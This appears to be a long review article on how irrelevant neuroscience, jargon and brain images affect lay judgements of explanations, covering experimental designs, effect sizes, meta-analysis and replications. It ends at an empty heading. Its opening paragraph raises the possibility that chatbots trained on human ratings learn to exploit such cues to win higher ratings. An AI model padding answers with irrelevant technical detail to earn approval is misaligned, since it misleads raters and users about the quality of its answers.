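# Irrelevant Technical Detail and Processing Fluency in Judgements of Explanations

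## How experiments measure whether an explanation seems good

Readers without specialist training often rate an explanation more highly when it contains scientific or mathematical material that adds nothing to its logic. Psychologists call this the seductive allure effect, after a 2008 paper in which Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues showed it with neuroscience. Such irrelevant detail is a cue, a feature that changes ratings without making the explanation better. Ease of reading, which psychologists study as processing fluency, can be another. Cues also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the chatbots might learn to produce whatever raises those ratings.

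Much of the evidence comes from short test items, and Weisberg's team wrote 18 of them. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) used a lightly edited version of one about the "curse of knowledge". The item begins with a finding. Researchers drew up a list of facts that about half of people know. They asked subjects which of the facts they knew, and then what percentage of other people would know each one. Subjects who knew a fact guessed too high. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess 80%, when the right answer was 50%.

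Participants then read an explanation of the finding. In the good version, people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular version is that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which restates the finding without giving a cause. The experimenters can add the same sentence to either version, stating that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry with a role in self-knowledge. This sentence names a brain region but doesn't explain why activity there would make people overestimate what others know.

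Lay readers are badly placed to judge whether the frontal lobe sentence is irrelevant, because a different fact about the brain might have narrowed down the cause. Experts have to make that judgement. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor reported in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) that neuroscientists agreed the jargon in the 2008 items did not explain why the phenomena happened.

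### The two-by-two design

Each of the two kinds of explanation appears with and without the added sentence, which makes four conditions. Participants usually rate the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). The averages below are invented to show what the experimenters look for.

| | Without the brain sentence | With the brain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.9 | 1.0 |
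| Circular explanation | −0.4 | 0.4 |

If readers judged only the logic, ratings would differ between the two rows but not between the two columns. The rows do differ, by 0.95 points on average, so these imaginary readers can tell the good explanation from the circular one. But explanations with the brain sentence average 0.7, and those without it average 0.25. This gap of 0.45 points is the seductive allure effect. The sentence adds 0.8 points to the circular explanation and only 0.1 to the good one, a difference that statisticians call an interaction. A cue that mainly raises ratings of bad explanations does more harm than one that raises all ratings equally. Some real experiments find this interaction and others do not.

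Experiments need more than one item. In an online study with all 18, Väth and colleagues found that ratings varied about as much with the phenomenon being explained as with whether the explanation was good or circular. Experimenters can reduce this noise by choosing their items, but their results are then somewhat less general. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) kept only four of the 18 items, for all of which pilot participants had consistently rated the circular explanation below the good one.

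The position of the added sentence may also matter. One of those four items showed a weaker effect of neuroscience, and Weisberg and colleagues suspected this was because all the neuroscience was in the opening sentence, separate from the explanation itself, where readers could more easily see that it explained nothing. Väth's team put the neuroscience in a separate sentence in every item to keep the wording of the explanation constant. This makes the comparison cleaner but may also make the neuroscience a weaker cue.

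### Satisfaction, convincingness, comprehensibility and understanding

Results also depend on what the experimenters ask. In most studies of the seductive allure effect, they ask about satisfaction. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo asked "How satisfying did you find this explanation", with answers from 1 to 7.

Convincingness is how much the reader agrees with the claim after reading. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, asked people how much they agreed with the conclusion of an article. Cruz and Lombrozo included a similar question about how true the reader thought the explanation was.

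Cruz and Lombrozo asked readers to rate how comprehensible the explanation was. They defined a comprehensible explanation as one whose text seems vivid, whose statements seem to connect, and in which readers feel able to separate the essential from the unimportant. These ratings are self-reports, so a reader can rate an explanation 7 out of 7 for comprehensibility and still have misread it completely.

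Measuring what a reader has understood requires a test. For the curse of knowledge, a test question might describe a teacher who knows the answer to an exam question and has to predict how many pupils will get it right. Participants would say whether the prediction will be too high or too low, and why. Any participant could work out the direction from the finding itself, but only those who had read the good explanation could give the reason. The frontal lobe sentence would not help participants explain it.

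Ratings of satisfaction and comprehensibility can move in opposite directions. Cruz and Lombrozo gave 737 people circular explanations of three unfamiliar phenomena, among them the flashes of light that some candy gives off when crushed. In the plain version, light appears because someone crushes the candy. Another version added a phrase about colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. Adding jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on the 7-point scale, while comprehensibility fell by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance. When the jargon replaced ordinary words, so that the length stayed the same, satisfaction still rose by 0.40 but comprehensibility fell by 0.48.

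Satisfaction, comprehensibility, belief and test scores can diverge because they measure different things. Satisfaction reflects whether readers feel that the "why" has been answered, and an unfamiliar term can give that feeling to someone who could not define it. Comprehensibility depends more on how easy the text is to read, and rare words make it harder. Belief depends heavily on what readers thought beforehand. In the curse-of-knowledge item, participants are also told that the finding is established fact, so there is little left to convince them of except the proposed cause. Extra material that doesn't help with the answer gives no reason to expect higher test scores. A rise in satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of a rise in any of the other three.

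### Who sees which version

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one side of a comparison, and the experimenters compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees both sides, and the experimenters compare each person's own ratings. Many studies mix the two. In 2008, Weisberg's team showed every novice both good and circular explanations, but each novice's explanations either all included neuroscience or all lacked it. For a class of 22 students, the team made both comparisons within subjects because the group was small.

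Researchers with small groups tend towards within-subjects designs because these have more statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones. This variation can hide a difference between separate groups, but most of it cancels when each person rates both versions. Lakens (2013) shows in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that if both sets of ratings have standard deviation s and correlate at r, the differences between each person's two ratings have standard deviation s × √(2(1 − r)), which shrinks as r grows. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly 390 people in each of two separate groups. If everyone rates both versions and the ratings correlate at 0.5, they need about 200 people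 in total.

Väth and colleagues have used both designs. In a lecture course at Göttingen, each student read one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a slip of paper and rated it. They collected ratings from 887 students between 2008 and 2022. The averages varied considerably from one year's class to the next, and a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings. Their online study was within-subjects, so each participant saw all four conditions, each with a different phenomenon.

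Showing each participant some explanations with neuroscience and some without increases statistical power, but it also lets participants compare the two kinds, and they may guess what the study is about. Outside the laboratory, people rarely read the same explanation with and without its neuroscience. To address this concern, Cruz and Lombrozo ran one experiment in which each person saw a social media post either with or without jargon. They also removed a question that drew attention to jargon, and found that jargon still raised satisfaction.

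In one of their 2015 experiments, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins instead had people choose the more satisfying of two explanations shown side by side. They conceded that this is less like ordinary life, where people seldom compare two explanations of the same phenomenon. But it resembles how companies collect preference data for AI systems, by asking raters which of two answers they prefer.

### How large an effect is

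Half a point is a larger share of a 4-point scale than of a 9-point scale, so researchers divide the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual ratings around their average. The result is called Cohen's d. In small samples d is slightly too large, and Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people in the two groups. The correction reduces d by about 4% when each group has ten people and by almost nothing when each has two hundred.

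In Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins's data, for example, good explanations had a mean rating of 0.58 (SD 1.68) and circular ones a mean of −0.13 (SD 1.80). Dividing the difference of 0.71 by a pooled standard deviation of about 1.74 gives an effect size of roughly 0.4. The gap between a reason and an empty restatement is only that large, so nobody should expect a sentence about the frontal lobe to produce an effect of 2.

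By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is "small" and 0.5 is "medium", but Lakens warns that these labels are arbitrary, and that an intervention with an effect of only 0.1 would matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. If each group's ratings form a bell curve, an effect can also be described by how much the two curves overlap and how often a random rating from one group is higher than a random rating from the other. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, give formulas for both. At 0.2, the curves share about 92% of their area, and a random rating from the higher group is above one from the lower group 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Even at 0.5, the curves still share about 80% of their area, and the rating from the higher group is above the other 64% of the time.

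Those percentages assume symmetrical curves of equal width. In simulations with skewed data or unequal spreads, Perugini and colleagues found that the overlap and win-rate figures were unreliable, while d remained reliable. Ratings on a scale that stops at +3 can easily cluster at one end, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

Researchers express the uncertainty in an estimate as an interval. If they repeated a study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, often also reports a prediction interval, which is the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. This range can be much wider than the confidence interval. For example, a pooled effect of 0.30 might have a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.40 and a prediction interval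 from −0.15 to 0.75. The average effect is then almost certainly above zero, but the next team, with its own items and participants, could well find no effect or a small one in the opposite direction. More studies will narrow the confidence interval but will not narrow the prediction interval much if the effect really does vary from one setting to another.

### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible, usually with the same materials. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis in a different way. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran a direct replication, reusing the 2008 items. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah ran a conceptual one, for which they wrote mock news articles about psychological research, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. The distinction is not always clear. Väth and colleagues used all 18 of the original phenomena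 in their online study, but they call it conceptual because they edited the wording, added a German version and changed the design.

The distinction between direct and conceptual replication matters most when a replication fails. After a failed conceptual replication, a defender of the original result can always blame the new materials. Michael and colleagues first tried to build on a published finding that brain images make accompanying text more credible. When those attempts failed, they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, which made their results much harder to explain away.

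### Seductive details in education

A separate body of education research has a confusingly similar name. It concerns "seductive details", which are interesting digressions in learning materials, and researchers usually measure their effect on learning. *Inconsistent seduction*, a 2021 review of this work, describes an early study by Garner and colleagues in which 93% of readers of a plain passage could report all of its main ideas, compared with 43% of readers whose passage included seductive details. Later studies found that seductive details also harmed problem-solving. Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, attribute the harm to overload, because the digressions use up mental capacity that the lesson needs.

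The two literatures use different material as well as different measures. A seductive detail is entertaining but off the subject, and textbook authors include it to hold students' interest. The frontal lobe sentence is not especially entertaining, and it looks like part of the explanation. Researchers also can't infer from a fall in what students remember whether readers would have rated the passage higher or lower, so findings from one literature can't substitute for findings from the other.

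## Irrelevant neuroscience text

In 2008 Weisberg's team showed their explanations to 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. Every group rated the good explanations higher than the circular ones. Väth and colleagues give the original averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones, on a scale from −3 to +3.

Irrelevant neuroscience narrowed that gap for the novices. It raised their ratings of circular explanations by about a point, from clearly unsatisfying to roughly neutral, but raised their ratings of good explanations only a little. The students reacted in the same way, and Weisberg and colleagues later described the students' attraction to neuroscience as stronger than the novices'. The experts rated circular explanations no higher when they included neuroscience, and rated good explanations lower.

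Training is the obvious reason for the experts' resistance, but the groups differed in other ways. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, noted that the experts were on average seven years older than the others, and that outsiders could not tell how the team had recruited the novices. Education, interests or values might account for some of the difference. Neuroskeptic admired the study but worried that readers already tired of brain scans in the newspapers would believe it too readily.

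### Length and sentence structure

Neuroskeptic's main objection was that the neuroscience versions were longer than the plain ones and offered two apparent explanations, one psychological and one neural, instead of one. Perhaps readers just liked the fuller answer. Neuroskeptic suggested adding a third condition with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience. The blogger Neurocritic (2014) pointed out in *The Smouldering Glances of Neuroscience Information* that Martha Farah and Cayce Hook also objected to the difference in length.

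Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, identified a subtler problem. In the plain circular version of the curse-of-knowledge item, the restatement came straight after the word "because", where it was hard to miss. In the neuroscience version, a mention of the frontal lobe came after "because", and the restatement moved to a separate sentence. The added material may have hidden the circularity just by moving the restatement. That would also explain why neuroscience helped only the circular explanations in 2008, since the good ones contained no circularity to hide.

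Weisberg and two new co-authors studied the effect of length in 2015. They recruited 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers and wrote a long and a short version of every explanation. One item described babies who look longer at a stage when they see one doll where they should expect two. To make the long version without neuroscience, the team added a remark that babies' understanding of numbers emerges early in life. To make the short version with neuroscience, they cut the text to the length of the original explanation without neuroscience. Each participant saw only one length, and saw neuroscience in all of the explanations or in none.

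Readers rated longer explanations higher than short ones (an average of 0.34 against 0.12) and explanations with neuroscience higher than those without (0.34 against 0.11). The two effects were independent, so length had inflated the original result but did not fully account for it. The remaining effect of neuroscience was small, at 0.23 points or about 0.13 standard deviations, which is a third of the gap between good and circular explanations in the same data. It also varied across items. Only two of the four showed a statistically clear effect, and one showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The model that best fitted the ratings had no interaction between neuroscience and quality, so there is no evidence here that neuroscience worked mainly on circular explanations.

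### Choosing between two explanations

The same team then asked 130 undergraduates and 130 online workers to choose the more satisfying of two explanations, one good and one circular, or to say that the two were equally satisfying. Participants chose the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did.

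Even in the mixed condition, where only the circular explanation contained neuroscience, people chose the good explanation more often than the circular one and "equal" combined. But they chose it about 12 percentage points less often than in the condition without neuroscience. Most of that drop came from undergraduates. Among the online workers, the difference between the two conditions was too small to distinguish from chance. The team did not test neuroscience in the good explanation alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have helped a good explanation as much as it helped a circular one.

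Participants also wrote a sentence or two about each choice. In the two conditions with neuroscience, 58% of these comments used a brain-related word, and in 84% of those, the participant treated the brain reference as a strength of the explanation. One participant preferred an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts". Others were not persuaded, including an undergraduate who wrote that "because of frontal lobe areas is not a sufficient explanation". The favourable comments suggest that at least some readers knowingly took neuroscience as a sign of quality, and were not just too distracted to notice the circularity.

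Neuroscience text did not need technical vocabulary to raise ratings. In a third experiment, with 170 participants, some explanations mentioned only "brain scans" and a "visual area", while others named fMRI and the parietal lobe. Both kinds averaged 0.29, against −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. The team took the ratings without neuroscience from their earlier experiment instead of collecting new ones, which weakens that comparison but does not affect the one between plain and technical wording. The result doesn't show that jargon is harmless in general, since Cruz and Lombrozo's readers liked circular explanations better when these mentioned leptons. For psychological phenomena, though, a plain mention of the brain seems to be enough to raise ratings.

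### Neuroscience against other sciences

If readers reward anything that sounds scientific, an irrelevant sentence about genetics should make an explanation as convincing as one about the brain does. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 385 students. They rewrote the 18 original items so that the superfluous sentence always followed a complete explanation, which removed the problem with sentence structure. The instructions told students that the findings were solid, that some explanations were more logically sound than others, and that their job was to judge the explanations. Each student rated both good and circular explanations, with different kinds of added information.

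In the first experiment, irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings of explanations by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.70-point difference between good and circular explanations. The text raised ratings of both good and circular explanations in all four experiments. Adding brain pictures did not raise ratings further.

For the second experiment, the researchers cut down the neuroscience text to make sure that none of it had explanatory power. For example, they replaced a description of frontal areas "previously shown to mediate attention" with a simple statement that areas in the frontal lobe were active. The benefit of neuroscience over no added information fell from 0.88 points to 0.48. The samples and page layouts also differed, so the fall may have other causes, but part of the original benefit could have come from readers who reasonably treated a hint about attention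 as informative.

The comparisons with other sciences came out as follows. All figures are differences in average rating, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Students | Neuroscience minus social science | Neuroscience minus hard science | Hard science minus social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.31 | not tested | not tested |
| 3 | 96 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 108 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.07 |

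The experiment with social science also answers the objection about length. The social science sentences were about as long as the neuroscience ones, but adding them raised ratings by only 0.18 points over no added information, which was not statistically significant.

Prestige does not explain the pattern well. The students admired the natural sciences far more than the social sciences, yet irrelevant natural science had a small advantage over irrelevant social science in one experiment and none in the other. The natural-science sentences were also no worse than the neuroscience ones. When 39 other students rated the sentences in isolation for how well each would fit in a textbook or academic publication, the natural-science ones averaged 5.03 out of 7 and the neuroscience ones 4.57.

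A sentence can be respectable in isolation but still look out of place. For the item about babies and arithmetic, the hard-science sentence gave a mathematical law relating the time of an eye movement to the distance and size of its target. The neuroscience sentence said that babies' brain scans showed activity in the parietal lobe. Neither explains why babies expect two dolls, but the parietal lobe at least sounds like part of what produces the expectation. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conceded that relevance is arguably part of an argument's quality. Their results show that readers prefer irrelevant neuroscience to irrelevant genetics or physics in explanations of the mind, but this may be because the neuroscience seems more relevant.

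### Feeling that one understands

Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah asked readers for several reactions to mock news articles about flawed psychological studies, and took account of their reasoning skills, thinking styles and prior beliefs. According to the abstract, which Neurocritic reproduces, irrelevant neuroscience led people to believe that they better understood the mechanism behind the behaviour. It had a smaller effect on their ratings of the article and the scientist.

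Felt understanding rose by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect. But readers of the neuroscience versions were no better at spotting the study's flaw and no more convinced by the study. Rhodes and colleagues described this as an illusion of explanatory depth, psychologists' term for people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

All of these measurements come from the same articles, so differences in materials can't explain the gap between how well readers felt they understood and how well they performed. Detecting a flaw is only one kind of understanding, but the neuroscience was irrelevant, so readers had nothing to learn from it about the mechanism. Readers of the neuroscience versions were more confident that they understood, but they were not measurably worse at finding the flaw.

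### What readers already believe

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, chose topics about which their participants had strong feelings. In their first experiment, 150 Americans read a newspaper article about an invented study in which violent offenders watched a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement, and then had a brain scan. In one version of the article, the scans differed between the two groups, and the lead researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime. In the other version, the scans did not differ, and the researcher concluded that it does not.

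Participants then answered ten questions about the study and about neuroscience, including how scientific the study was and how persuasive they found its neuroscience. Supporters of the death penalty rated the research more favourably when it found a deterrent effect, and opponents rated it more favourably when it found none. A second experiment, with 149 people and an article about whether a fetus feels pain, produced the same reversal between supporters and opponents of abortion. This reversal accounted for about 6% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings in the first experiment and about 12% in the second.

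These results address a different question from the seductive allure effect. Every participant read about neuroscience, and Weisberg and colleagues pointed out that the study would have needed a version without it to show whether it raised ratings overall. The brain scans were also the article's evidence rather than an irrelevant addition. Scurich and Shniderman do show that people apply motivated reasoning to neuroscience, accepting evidence for what they already believe and looking for flaws in the rest. On a divisive subject, prior belief can determine whether a reader counts the neuroscience in an article's favour at all.

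### Sixty experiments pooled

Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin's meta-analysis of people without expertise in the relevant field combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations in total. (Väth and colleagues mistakenly give 13,800.) Some experiments added neuroscience text to an explanation, others added brain images, and others gave neuroscientific evidence to mock jurors.

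The average effect was g = 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. If ratings follow bell curves, a random reader of the neuroscience version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 57% of the time. The prediction interval was much wider, from −0.22 to 0.72. If true effects also follow a bell curve across settings, roughly one new setting in seven would have an effect below zero.

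Eight experiments had effects unusually far from the average. Five had large positive effects, between 0.61 and 1.14, and three had negative ones. Without these eight, the average falls to 0.20 and the prediction interval narrows to 0.00–0.40. Bennett and McLaughlin had no reason to remove these experiments other than the experiments' results, and some of the largest effects came from Weisberg's own items, which are the most direct tests of the original claim. They reported the overall average with and without the eight, but left them out when comparing types of experiment.

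They had planned two of those comparisons in advance. The effect was larger in experiments where each person saw material both with and without neuroscience (0.28) than in experiments that compared separate groups (0.18). The effect in separate groups matters more for everyday reading, where people usually see only one version. Neuroscience text also had a stronger effect than brain images.

The most relevant comparison between satisfaction and convincingness was unplanned. After looking at the data, Bennett and McLaughlin noticed that the results seemed to depend on what the experimenters had asked. In experiments with separate groups, the effect of irrelevant neuroscience text was 0.28 on ratings of satisfaction, quality or felt understanding, but only 0.09 on convincingness. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader given the neuroscience text would give the higher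 rating about 58% of the time in the first case and 52.5% in the second.

Researchers noticed this pattern in the data and then tested it on the same data, which tends to make a pattern look stronger than it is. Also, 11 of the 18 experiments on convincingness were the original study of brain images and the ten attempts by Michael and colleagues to repeat it, so the figure of 0.09 is largely a result about pictures, which have weak effects anyway. The satisfaction figure draws more heavily on text. The other seven experiments on convincingness also found little, with effects from −0.08 to 0.12. Rhodes and colleagues provide better support for the distinction between satisfaction and convincingness, because they found it with a single set of articles. The distinction is probably real, but the exact ratio of 0.28 to 0.09 is unreliable.

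Publication bias may have inflated all of these averages. Small experiments give imprecise estimates, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, but in this collection few small experiments had null or negative results. Bennett and McLaughlin found four unpublished studies, only one of which had a significant result, and their own unpublished experiment had an effect of 0.04. They also offered an explanation for the gap that does not involve publication bias. Seven of the 11 smallest experiments measured satisfaction or quality, where effects may be larger, though this explanation relies on the same unplanned comparison.

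They also calculated that 5,270 missing null results would be needed to make the average effect statistically non-significant. This is good evidence that there is some effect, but it gives little evidence about its size, since far fewer missing studies could lower the average from 0.25 to 0.15. The meta-analysis found no clear sign that the effect has faded as the public has become used to neuroscience. The estimated decline of 0.011 standard deviations a year was too small to distinguish from no change.

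### Replications since the meta-analysis

With a prediction interval that wide, some later replications should disappoint, and some have. The 887 Göttingen students in the classroom study by Väth and colleagues each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation from −2 to +2, with these averages:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
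| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience barely raised ratings of the circular explanation and lowered ratings of the good one by more than half a point, which is closer to how the experts reacted in 2008 than how the novices did. But the participants were second- and third-year students of biology and biochemistry. They also rated the explanation during a session on science communication in which the lecturer had discussed the need for clarity, which may have turned them against a superfluous sentence. The only item was the curse of knowledge, and the result might be specific to it. There is some evidence for this in the team's online study, where participants with moderate expertise also preferred the good explanation of that item without neuroscience.

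The online study used all 18 items and is the better test. Väth's team hoped for 1,000 participants, stopped recruiting at 584 and could use the ratings of 430. Neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise rose. The team had predicted a three-way interaction, in which the difference between neuroscience's effects on good and circular explanations would depend on expertise. They found neither this nor the simpler interaction from 2008, in which neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones.

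This counts as a partial replication, since the effect on laypeople reappeared despite the changes to the materials and design. The results did not support the claim that neuroscience mainly raises ratings of bad explanations, and neither did Fernandez-Duque's four earlier experiments. Väth's team had fewer than half the participants they had planned for, so they could easily have missed a modest interaction, but they would not easily have missed one as large as that reported in 2008. The gap between good and circular explanations was also modest, with average ratings of 0.89 and 0.20. Ratings varied about as much from item to item, so a different choice of items could have led to a different conclusion.

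A related effect has more clearly failed to replicate. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered online experiments on irrelevant jargon from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. The experiments did not reproduce the earlier finding that such jargon raises ratings. They leave open whether irrelevant neuroscience raises ratings of psychological explanations, where Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found it more appealing than other hard science, but they make it harder to assume that the effect carries over from one pair of sciences to another. Cruz and Lombrozo reported positive results with jargon in the same year, so the recent evidence on technical detail in general is divided.

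### Who resists it

Väth and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of expertise in an online study with six levels of participants, from people with no high school diploma to postdoctoral researchers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. In their statistical model, adding neuroscience about doubled the odds of a higher rating over a lower one for people with only a high school diploma, as did replacing a circular explanation with a good one. The estimated effect of neuroscience fell to zero a little above the level of a natural science degree. For the most expert group, neuroscience cut the odds of a higher rating by about 40%.

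These figures assume that each step up the scale matters equally. The lower steps measure general education and the upper steps measure training in neuroscience, so the scale can't show which of the two protects people. Bennett and McLaughlin think the literature favours specific knowledge. Scientists from other fields still preferred explanations with irrelevant detail, whereas specialists in personnel selection were not misled by neuroscience attached to personality tests, which they knew well.

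A course or two in neuroscience does not seem to be enough to protect readers. The neuroscience students in the 2008 study were as susceptible as the novices, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found no difference between students of introductory and physiological psychology. They also gave students logic puzzles and questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Students who did well on these were often better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but were about as susceptible to neuroscience as everyone else. Skill at logic helps a reader notice circular reasoning, but a reader probably needs some knowledge of frontal lobes to recognise that frontal lobe activity is irrelevant to an explanation.

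Even that knowledge does not protect people consistently. The experts in Väth's online study rated circular explanations lower when they contained neuroscience, which the experts in the 2008 study had not done. But some people with years of academic experience in neuroscience or a related field rated a bare restatement of the finding +2 or +3.

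## Brain images, equations and charts

Where Weisberg's team added words to explanations, other researchers have added brain scans, equations, bar charts and chemical formulas, and have reported that these also make readers think better of a text. Such cues would be easy to exploit, because a reader can notice a scan or an equation without following the argument around it. But most of these findings have less support than the finding about neuroscience text.

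### The first experiments with brain images

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students at Colorado State University three short, invented news articles about brain-imaging studies. One argued that watching television improves mathematical skill because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The conclusion doesn't follow, since one region can be active in many unrelated tasks. McCabe and Castel put a similar mistake in every article to give readers some reason for doubt.

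Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same result and one without a picture. They rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that the scientific reasoning in each article made sense. Ratings were highest for the articles with brain images. Bar graphs did not raise these ratings, although students thought articles with either kind of picture were better written than articles with none.

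The second experiment tested whether any colourful, complicated picture would have the same effect. In it, 128 students saw one article with a brain image and another with a coloured map of activity across the scalp, which is about as complex but looks much less like a brain. The brain images came out narrowly ahead again, but their advantage passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

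In their third experiment, McCabe and Castel used a real article from the BBC website, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which contained no errors of reasoning. They gave it to 108 students, with or without a brain image, and asked whether they agreed that brain imaging could work as a lie detector. This question measured how convincing the article was, whereas the first two experiments asked participants to judge the reasoning. The image raised agreement by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with effects of 0.26 and 0.20 in the earlier experiments.

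McCabe and Castel said that the effect was not large, but other writers were less careful. Michael and colleagues later collected examples, including a warning in a medical journal that brain images "can be extremely misleading".

McCabe and Castel also described their brain images and bar graphs as informationally equivalent, but Martha Farah and Cayce Hook disagreed. The bar graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image showed the position and shape of the active areas, which were similar for television and arithmetic. The article's argument relied on that similarity, so readers who gave the image more weight than the graph were responding to evidence. The scalp maps in the second experiment were also less precise than the brain images. If Farah and Hook are right, the images were not irrelevant technical detail.

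The extra evidence is weak, though, because even a perfect match between the two scans would not show that television improves anyone's arithmetic. The objection also applies less to the third experiment, where the conclusion did not depend on two scans looking alike.

### Ten replications

Michael and colleagues chose the third experiment for their ten replications because it had produced the largest effect. They used the original materials and told participants that the study was about visual and verbal learning styles. The 1,971 participants included online workers, psychology students, high school students in Wellington and members of the public.

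In five of the experiments, participants read the unaltered article, and in the other five they read a version with an extra 100 words in which experts criticised its conclusion. McCabe and Castel had used both versions, and in their raw data the image had a larger effect with the criticism (d = 0.56) than without it (d = 0.31). This is odd, since criticism should make readers more careful. Using both versions gave Michael's team the best chance of replicating the effect.

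The effect of the brain image mostly did not reappear in ten new experiments. The difference between readers with and without the image ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points on the four-point scale and averaged about 0.04, compared with 0.26 in the original data. Pooling the new and original data gave an average difference of 0.07 points, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

In one of the ten experiments, with 68 members of the public, the image raised agreement by a statistically significant 0.32 points (p = .048). If Michael's team had run only that experiment, they could have reported a successful replication with a larger effect than the original.

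To test whether the public had become wary of neuroscience since 2008, Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of Weisberg's experiment with text, in which 797 online workers rated circular explanations. In the pooled results of the replications and the original experiment, neuroscience text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). The workers came from the same online labour market as about 1,250 of the participants in the image experiments, so people in that market still responded to neuroscience in words.

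The two sets of replications used different measures as well as different cues. The text experiments measured satisfaction, while the image experiments measured convincingness, which neuroscience seems to affect less in general. Michael and colleagues also noted that the BBC article was already about brain scans, so its wording may have produced any effect of neuroscience before readers considered the picture. Fernandez-Duque's results support this second explanation, because pictures added nothing to neuroscience text there either, even though the students were rating satisfaction.

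### Interest, felt understanding and court cases

Hook and Farah (2013) asked a wider range of questions in *Look Again*, which compared brain scans with bar charts and ordinary photographs in three online experiments with 988 people. In the first, 180 people rated short, invented descriptions of research from 0 to 100. Those who saw scans found the research more interesting (an average of 78, against 70 for both photographs and charts) but did not rate the reasoning significantly better. They also rated the research more innovative and more deserving of public money than the chart group did, but not more so than the photograph group.

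Even the extra interest disappeared in the larger experiments. Hook and Farah switched to real news stories about overeating, bullying and love of babies, subjects on which a brain scan might seem more striking. Among 614 people in the last experiment, agreement with the articles' conclusions averaged 3.72 out of 5 with scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with charts. Hook and Farah had also expected people who think of the mind as separate from the brain to react differently to scans, but those people did not. None of these experiments included an article without a picture, so a scan might still make an article more convincing, as any other illustration might. The replications by Michael's team did compare articles with and without a scan.

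Felt understanding may be an exception. In an experiment by Ikeda and colleagues, which Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis covers, readers who saw brain pictures judged their own understanding of the material to be better than readers who saw a bar graph did, but they did no better on objective measures. Rhodes and colleagues found a similar pattern with neuroscience text. Researchers who ask only about agreement would miss this effect.

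A persuasive but uninformative scan could do the most harm in court, but the evidence there is fairly reassuring. *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) reports on 1,476 people eligible for jury service who read summaries of criminal cases in which an expert testified that a mental disorder excused the defendant. Adding brain images to the testimony had no effect on their decisions.

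Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, described a court case to laypeople and showed them either an image of the defendant's brain or a bar graph of brain activity. People paid attention to the image and the graph differently, but their judgements of the case did not differ in the way a bias towards brain images would predict.

### When readers can compare

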